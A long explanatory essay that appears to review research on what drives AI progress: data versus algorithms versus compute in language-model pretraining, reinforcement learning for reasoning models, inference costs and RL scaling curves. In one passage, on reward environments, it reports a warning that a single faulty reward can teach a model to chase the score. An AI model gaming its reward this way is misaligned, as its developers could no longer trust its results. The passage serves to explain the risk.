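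AlphaFold 2 is also weak on proteins that change shape. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a version of AlphaFold 2 retrained without the proteins' alternative shapes. This version predicted 57% of those shapes correctly but systematically failed on large changes. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, credit some of the original program's successes to structures it had seen in training.

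Additional data may matter more for the next gains. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules, such as drugs, within five years. If predictions of drug binding then improve sharply with little change in method, data will have caused that jump, though it did not cause the one in 2020.

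## Language-model training, 2019 to 2025: separating data, algorithms and scale

AlphaFold 2 and its competitors had the same public archive, so differences in data could not explain its lead. Language models can rarely be compared this cleanly. Between 2019 and 2025, their developers bought more compute, gathered and filtered more text, and changed the network and its training almost every year, and they often made all these changes in the same new model.

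Researchers measure an improvement in training data or methods by its efficiency gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given score. To find the sources of these gains, they can fit an equation to results from many published models, remove innovations one at a time from a modern training setup, or train models with every combination of old and new components. These approaches have given very different answers, partly because they measured different things.

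### Fitting an equation to published models

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) provided the standard estimate for several years. It analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 using the scaling law for model size and training text, but multiplied each model's parameters and tokens by factors that grow exponentially with its publication date. If the factor for parameters doubled every two years, for example, a billion parameters in 2022 would be as effective as two billion in 2020. The fitted factors implied that the compute needed to predict standard test texts equally well halved about every eight months, an almost threefold gain in efficiency each year.

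From 2014 to 2023, this rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, which is 58% of the combined growth on a log scale. When Ho and colleagues used the fitted equation itself to compare pairs of models, they attributed between 60% and 95% of the improvement to scaling, depending on the pair. The share was highest for the step from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2.

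The eight-month figure is much less certain than its frequent use suggests. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a range of 2 to 22 months, so the yearly gain could be from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate with any equation. The equation also cannot be used to separate the effect of better text from that of better use of the same text.

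In a later essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho described another weakness of his estimate. It assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any one time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill calculated that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives each company its own term in the equation. Among the most capable models, scaling accounts for more than the total improvement because some of the other terms are negative. Small models have needed less and less compute to reach a similar score, and industry-wide methods and company-specific advantages contribute about equally to that reduction.

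### Removing one innovation at a time

Experiments avoid many of these problems because the researcher controls what changes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most replacements had little effect on efficiency. A newer activation function, the simple operation that each layer applies to its signals, improved efficiency by a factor of only 1.17. A newer way of representing word order improved it by a factor of 1.44, and different schedules for the size of training adjustments differed by less than 5%. The largest gains, a factor of 1.87 each, came from moving a normalisation step and from a better procedure for adjusting the parameters.

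Such gains do not simply multiply. Multiplying four of the individual results gives a combined gain of 3.43-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four changes at once, the gain was only 1.33-fold. Engineers choose the parts of a network to work together, so one old part may do more harm in a modern network than it did in its original one. The size of the discrepancy depends on the calculation. The 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted to runs of several sizes, while comparing individual runs instead gives 2.7-fold.

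A change that helps a tiny model may do nothing for a large one. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer tests each change on a "ladder" of increasingly large models and accepts it only if it reliably saves compute at every size without harming stability or test scores. The developer also restricts the text given to the smaller models so that they repeat it about as often as the final model will. Otherwise, a strict filter could look good in the tests, where fresh text is plentiful, but fail in the final run, where it is scarce.

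### Gains that grow with compute

In their most important experiment, Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the transformer at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gain quadrupled because compute grew thirtyfold, with both methods unchanged.

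The gain from a new method grows with scale when loss falls faster with compute under the new method than under the old one. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to 1/C^0.04 under the old method and 1/C^0.05 under the new one, where C is training compute. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.05/0.04), or C^1.25, so the gain, which is the ratio of the old method's compute to the new one's, grows as C^0.25. If the gain is tenfold at 10^18 FLOP, it is a hundredfold at 10^22 FLOP.

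Suppose a laboratory adopts the new method in 2018 and raises its compute from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP by 2022, changing nothing else. Measured against the old method, its algorithms seem to have improved another tenfold, or 78% a year, though this further gain would not have appeared if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Measured against the new method, its algorithms did not improve after 2018. Gundlach and colleagues give a real example, in which a series of increasingly large modern transformers gains about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

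They then extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a leading model in 2023 by their measure.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two gains grow with compute and together make up 88% of the total. Most of the 22,000-fold gain in the earlier regression would then come from two changes that became more valuable as compute budgets grew, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

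The exact total deserves little weight. The abstract of the same paper gives 6,930, and the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so reaching the budget in the table requires extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. If the gain grew as C^0.35 instead of C^0.25 over that range, the result would be more than three times larger. Few researchers have studied how to tune LSTMs at scale, so better tuning might also narrow the gap.

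The list of innovations is also incomplete. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to an argument based on these results, names many methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including a more compact form of attention and training to predict several tokens at once. Their study covers nothing after 2023. It also credits the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that put this gain at sevenfold and twentyfold and found that it grows with compute. Correcting for these gaps would raise the total, but a mixture-of-experts gain that grows with compute would also strengthen the case that compute matters.

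Forethought, a research organisation, used an earlier version of the results to estimate how much efficiency would have improved without more compute. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. On a log scale, about half of the apparent algorithmic progress depended on the extra compute, and nearly all of the rest came from the switch to the transformer.

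### Seven years of recipes and seven years of text

Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han (2026) experimented with training text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, written for the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on every combination of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of pages selected partly by a program that predicts which ones will improve a model.

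Patel and Han trained all their models with the same tokenizer, at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, they searched for the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Losses on different text collections are not comparable, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They then calculated how much less compute each newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

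At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a 12.0-fold gain and the newer recipe a 3.7-fold gain. Because the gains multiply, their logarithms add, and each one's share of the total can be calculated on a log scale. The natural logarithms are 2.48 and 1.31, so the text accounts for 66% of the total gain and the recipe for 34%.

Those shares assume that the two gains are independent. Patel and Han found that adding a fixed effect for each recipe to a fixed effect for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining 12% is noise, since they trained only one model per combination for this comparison. But the gains in compute overlapped much more than this suggests. If they were independent, the 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The effects on scores can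 be additive even when the compute savings don't multiply, because the saving depends on how steeply the score rises with compute.

If each separate gain is relative to the 2019 baseline, this overlap makes the shares depend on which change comes first. The better text accounts for 92% of the combined gain when it is changed before the recipe and 52% when it is changed after, an average of 72%. Better text is therefore the larger cause in this experiment in either order, but saying that it mattered exactly three times as much as the recipe would be too precise.

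The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the much simpler OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test.

nanochat, a small open-source project, provides a rough check from outside the experiment. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests dividing this 600-fold saving into sixfold from cheaper hardware, eightfold from better text, fivefold from better learning methods and 2.5-fold from more efficient software. These are guesses, but better text is again the largest factor among them.

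The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. Patel and Han started in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' table had already happened. They also found the best balance of model size and amount of training text for every recipe, which removes the Chinchilla gain from their comparison. That left only the many smaller changes to the model, which Gundlach and colleagues had also found to have modest effects.

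### Would large models benefit as much from better text?

GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much training compute as the largest models in Patel and Han's experiment. Patel and Han give several reasons to expect different results at that scale. Much research on model design makes large training runs possible by preventing numerical failures or reducing memory use, which saves no compute in a small run that would have worked anyway. Some improvements help mainly with long documents, and others reduce the computing resources needed to run the finished model.

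Text quality may also matter less for a large model. A small model uses some of its limited capacity on low-quality text, while a large one may be able to learn from the same text without losing much. Strict filtering leaves so little text that developers have to train a large model on it dozens of times. The shortage is worse because they now train models on up to 100 times more text than they would under the Chinchilla balance between model size and data, to get a smaller model that is cheap to run.

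In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text seemed unlikely ever to catch up with models trained on most of the filtered versions. At 330 million or more, they beat the models trained on all five filtered versions after enough training. Large models could even benefit from extra pages with the words in random order, presumably because related words still appeared on the same page.

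However, the unfiltered text gave better results only with a great deal of compute. For a billion-parameter model, it overtook text selected by a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but only after about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. For a web archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will do better at around 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less. Their result suggests that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows, but it gives no reason to think leading developers should stop filtering now.

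Evidence from somewhat larger models suggests that the gain from text persists. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of web collections at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. The newest collection had a claimed tenfold advantage, but most of the older ones were within a factor of three of each other. Nobody has published an experiment at the scale of a leading model that compares several training recipes and tests each one with each text collection.

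### Estimates of the yearly rate

In his essay, Anson Ho collected estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including margins of error. The table compares some of these with the two sets of experiments.

| Source | Approach | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Equation | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Equation | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Direct comparison of models | 10 | 2 to 400 |
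| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | Not given |
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |

Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the noise in their own runs, not the uncertainty about whether the result holds for larger models or other tests. Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 paper introduced the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, also had too little data to check whether the rate depends on scale.

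The highest figures come from directly comparing the first model to reach a given score with later models that reach it using less compute. Few models qualify, so one unusual pair can skew the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a similarly capable model, and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 244 million-fold in a year. More careful versions of the method still give high rates, and the Epoch AI essay lists one with a median of 16-fold a year.

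Critics dispute whether such a rate counts as progress, because it measures how fast others catch up. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. That reduction is real for someone asking how soon a smaller company could copy a leading model, but critics object that the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Later developers may also have trained their models with the tests in mind, and some newer models use far more compute to answer each question.

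The catch-up rate is too high for forecasting when a new ability will first appear, because catching up can rely on distillation, which needs a teacher model that already has the ability. Ho's best guess for all kinds of training was about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This estimate includes gains made after pretraining, which the experiments above do not cover.

### If better text is the main cause

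A forecaster who attributes past gains to more training text should estimate how much text is left. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of 200 to 500 trillion tokens for the whole internet, while one widely used filtered collection has 3.8 trillion. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would use about 41 trillion tokens, about eleven times that collection. Repeating text helps for about four passes before returns diminish, which would make the collection equivalent to 15 trillion tokens at most.

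Developers who want small models need far more training data. At 600 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4, the same run would use 224 trillion tokens, which is within the estimated range for the entire internet. Most of the collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web archive, and better selection cannot keep giving large gains indefinitely. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post about an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, predicts that text will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will slow.

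Synthetic text, written by AI models, might postpone this. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrites each document up to 16 times, as questions, tables or lists of frequently asked questions. The study's compute figures exclude the rewriting, since developers can do it in advance. Yet at two operations per parameter, writing a token takes about 3.4 billion operations, nearly as many as the 3.6 billion needed to train the study's largest model on it. Counting only the training would therefore attribute some of the effect of extra compute to better data. The compute used for rewriting matters less if many models share the rewritten text.

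Patel and Han did not test synthetic text and regard its value as an important open question. They also report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that improving a text collection mostly means trying a selection rule, training a model and checking its score. AI systems could do this largely by themselves, which could speed up progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that shortages of data would slow AI-driven progress without stopping it. If so, the date when text runs out does not reliably predict when progress will end.

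### If scale is the main cause

If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Many forecasts instead add the two as if they were independent. On Forethought's figures, efficiency doubled about every seven months with compute growing and about every 13 months with compute fixed. Over five years, the first rate gives a gain of about 380-fold and the second about 25-fold. Even the lower figure may be too optimistic, because it depends on the one-time switch to the transformer.

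Discovering better algorithms may also depend on compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A method that makes little difference in a small run may prove useful only in a large one, which gives an advantage to companies that can afford large runs. Future progress could therefore be faster or slower than past rates suggest. Much larger runs, for example, could reveal methods that nobody has had reason to try.

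Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the correction is small if a company measures its progress every year. In his hypothetical example, the 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the 2025 method would need 10^26 to match it, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the 2026 method is trained with only the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold. The C^0.25 rule above would predict the same drop for a threefold difference in compute. The distortion becomes large only when someone compares new models with a method many years old, as the long regressions did. Companies could settle the matter by publishing both figures, but few outsiders have seen either.

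Scale explains recent progress less well than it explains progress before 2023. In early 2026, Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely reason. He counted the practice tasks that developers now build for reinforcement learning as data. These tasks account for part of the billions of dollars that OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data.

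## Reasoning models, 2024 to 2026: gains from reinforcement learning

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and other developers followed within months. After pretraining, the developers added a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress on several measures of ability sped up around the same time. Pretraining explains little of the early gain, but other things changed besides reinforcement learning, and researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities at all.

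### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Training starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems, each with a program that marks answers. For a maths problem, the program compares the final number with the known one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

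The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a widely copied version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It weights each attempt by

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the attempt's reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong), m is the average reward over all attempts at the same problem, and s is their standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average and the problem teaches the model nothing. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries would have at least one success among eight attempts less than 1% of the time. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

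The problems used to train a reasoning model are data, since people collect or write them before training. The model's attempts are experience, because the model generates them by acting and a program scores the result, just as the rules of Go determined who won AlphaGo Zero's practice games. AlphaGo Zero learned more from each game because its search produced a target for every move, while a reasoning model gets one right-or-wrong score for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. AlphaGo Zero's opponent also improved as it did, but a fixed set of problems becomes too easy, so developers have to build harder ones.

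The marking program can also be faulty. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to the same report, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that a mistake in even one reward can teach a model to chase the score.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, so if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference probably comes from what was done after pretraining. Kaplan made this comparison using OpenAI's published losses, and the table adds Epoch AI's own scores. Anthropic computes its own version of the ECI from internal and public benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

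| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the ECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

On Anthropic's version, o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o. Models without long reasoning had been gaining about 6 points a year on Epoch's version, so a 22-point gain would have taken them 3.7 years. It took 11 months, which put o3 about 2.7 years ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch's own scores give a gap of 18.3 points and a lead of about 2.1 years.

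Almost none of o3's gain came from lower loss. GPT-4.5 reduced the loss by 0.028 and scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. At that rate, o3's reduction of 0.002 would add less than one point. o3 also scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has the lower loss.

Mowshowitz questions whether OpenAI's loss series corrects for the change in tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but this doesn't affect the comparison here because GPT-4o and o3 use the same tokenizer. A more serious limitation is that OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and two models can predict code equally well while differing elsewhere. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed which pretrained model each product uses. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes the products as combinations of a base model, rounds of reasoning training and distillation, which outsiders can only guess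 at from prices and knowledge cutoff dates.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's text, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

DeepSeek's models provide a cleaner test because the company disclosed their base model. All four models below were built from the same pretrained network, which was finished in December 2024. The scores come from Epoch AI.

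| Model | Reasons at length first | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | No | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 | No | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | Yes | 142.0 |

With pretraining held fixed, the score rose by 8.9 points in five months. Better post-training could produce about 4 of those points without long reasoning. The margins of error are several points wide, so the total is more reliable than the individual steps.

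### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether these gains had changed the overall trend. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

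A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch judged the curves on their forecasts. It fitted each one to the early data only, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of results, then added another data point and repeated.

On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that reasoning models follow a separate, faster line.

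In Epoch's later update, which uses data from September 2026, reasoning models improve by 14 ECI points a year and other models by 6. When o1-preview came out, the two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the other line. A quarter of that gap comes from the initial jump and the rest from the steeper slope.

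The timing fits less well with the explanation that reasoning models caused the acceleration. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and that time horizons began growing faster in October. According to Epoch AI's summary of that work, the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before the acceleration and about 15 afterwards.

Models without long reasoning also improved faster in this period. The best of them gained only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then 11 in the following year, nearly twice their average rate. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on these models, or training them on reasoning models' outputs or better text. A fit to so few models cannot show exactly when the acceleration began, but some of it probably does not depend on long written reasoning.

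WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at WeirdML's conditions, which give a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. If that is right, the gains from reinforcement learning transferred poorly even to a similar kind of programming. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover maths and programming, where answers are easy to check, and domains without checkable answers may have gained less.

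### Training, longer answers and inference spending

Reinforcement learning, visible reasoning and greater inference compute arrived together, and each makes the others more useful. Written reasoning lets a model try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning trains it to do this well, so longer answers improve results enough to justify the extra compute. In OpenAI's chart for o1, training raised the score somewhat at a fixed answer length. It also let the model benefit from answers about 30 times longer, which raised the score by considerably more. That second gain depended on both training and inference, because the model could not have used the extra length without the training.

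In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that give a rough idea of the effect of long reasoning. The version that answers directly scored 139.0 on Epoch's index, and the version that reasons first scored 144.8. The two versions were also trained differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of inference compute alone.

Inference compute can also vary without further training. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize, on how an early version of o3 performed on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o had scored 5%, while o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The extra compute therefore added about 12 points, far less than the gap of about 71 points between GPT-4o and o3 at the lower-compute setting. Even at that setting, though, o3 used far more compute per puzzle than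 GPT-4o, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

Forecasters care whether gains come from training or inference because a company pays for training once but for inference on every task. If progress depended on ever larger inference bills, it would lose its practical value once an AI system cost more than a person. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cost of the best performance METR measures has plausibly been growing exponentially. If the tasks models can complete become three times longer each year and cost three times as much, models stay equally competitive with people. If costs grow faster than that, models become less competitive even as they become more capable.

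Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view, and a follow-up analysis of METR's data supports it. The follow-up compared the cost of a model's successful attempts with the cost of paying a person to do the same tasks. For tasks near a model's 50% time horizon, the model cost about 3% as much, and the ratio did not rise from one generation to the next. Even when the analysis counted only successes that cost at most one thirty-second as much as paying a person, time horizons doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cost cap.

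Ord's higher figures come partly from his method. He divided the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by that horizon, but expensive successes on much longer tasks determine the budget. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range.

The Redwood result covers mainly successful attempts, and the long tasks that models complete may be the cheap ones. It also compares spending with wages and does not measure computation. If tasks get ten times longer and the cost ratio stays at 3%, spending per task still rises tenfold, and compute may rise even more because token prices are falling. This is good evidence that rising costs have not made the trend unaffordable, but it does not show that models would have improved as much without the extra inference. Epoch AI adds that the inference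 price of a given level of ability falls quickly, because smaller models soon match the larger ones that first reached it.

### Progress at fixed pretraining loss

The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 involves two models from one company. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published in November 2026, asked how much a larger group of models had improved beyond what their pretraining loss would predict. He used 19 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. Then he fitted

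ECI = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

The coefficient c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52% as large. The equation explained 90% of the variation in scores, and the results were similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text.

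The release date is a proxy for everything that improved over time apart from loss, so the 6.9 points include any gains from longer reasoning, distillation from stronger closed models, and training aimed at the benchmarks, as well as from reinforcement learning. Later models also tend to have lower loss, which makes the effects of release date and loss hard to separate with only 19 models. Using only one developer's models changed the estimate more, to 52%, which is still within the margin of error.

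The regression also misses the first jump because every model in it already reasons at length, so it can measure only how fast reasoning models have improved since. Subtracting 6.9 from 13.3 leaves 6.4 points a year, very close to the 6 that Epoch found for models without long reasoning. That would fit with pretraining continuing at its old pace and later training doubling the total. The match may be a coincidence, since one figure describes all 19 models and the other only those that set records.

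Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. OpenAI's history looks more extreme. Mowshowitz infers from its loss figures that, except for GPT-4.5, progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

### New ability, or better use of an old one?

Pretraining may have supplied the ability even if most of the gain arrived afterward. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes roughly this position in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He describes the other methods as "mostly harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. On this view, GPT-4o's base model could already do much of what o3 does, but did it too rarely to be useful.

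In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. They gave each model k attempts at a problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called pass@k. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when k was 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The pattern held for maths, programming and visual reasoning, and for six reinforcement learning algorithms.

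Suppose, for example, that half the problems on a test are fairly easy and half are hard, and that training leads the model to use mainly approaches that work for the easy ones.

| | Easy problems, one attempt | Hard problems, one attempt | Whole test, one attempt | Whole test, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

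Reinforcement learning nearly triples the model's single-attempt score, but the model loses its ability to solve half of the test problems. When allowed seven or more attempts per problem, the model scores higher without this training.

Critics objected that a model can reach a correct final number through bad reasoning, especially when it has hundreds of chances. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they solved. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked this systematically by having another model judge the reasoning as well as the answer. Under this stricter rule, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. The result depends on how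 reliable the judging model is.

Another reply was that the training runs had been too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles as well as maths and code. On some of the puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, but the trained model succeeded almost every time. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some maths tests where it was already strong, the trained model's success over many attempts hardly improved or fell, as in the earlier study.

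In experiments with artificial tasks, researchers can know exactly what a model has seen before. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model learned to solve problems combining more than two, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining text in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. Reinforcement learning produced true gains, visible even when the model was allowed 128 attempts per problem, only if the practice problems were slightly beyond what it could reliably do.

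These results are fairly consistent with each other. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reinforce, so it can only build on what a model already does sometimes. A short training run on familiar maths problems mostly makes existing successes more frequent, while a long run on gradually harder problems can extend a model's abilities much further, as it did for AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves. Nobody outside the leading companies can say which description fits o3 better, because OpenAI has not published how often o3's base model succeeds in hundreds of attempts.

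The practical importance of the dispute also depends on whether answers can be checked. A user with a reliable checking program could run a weak model 256 times and keep the correct answer, using 256 times the compute. But when nobody can check the answers, an ability that appears once in 256 attempts is useless until training makes it dependable.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Published results on scaling mostly show that models keep improving with more compute, but that each further gain takes more compute than the last. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 improved log-linearly over many thousands of training steps, which means that each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. If going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds 10 points, adding another 10 points requires going from 1,000 steps to 10,000.

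Such a line cannot continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that an S-shaped curve described their runs:

R = R₀ + (M − R₀) / (1 + (K/C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting rate, M is the ceiling, K is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 70%, and B is 1. Going from a tenth of K to K adds 20.5 points, and the next tenfold increase adds another 20.5. The tenfold increase after that adds only 4. A forecaster who extended the first two steps in a straight line would have predicted about five times the actual gain for the third.

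Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped a model approach it sooner. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A run that seems to have stopped improving may therefore have reached only the limit of its method, and a better method could bring further gains. Khatri and colleagues correctly predicted the result of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its first half, but the prediction covered only a doubling of compute and was tested on problems similar to those used in training.

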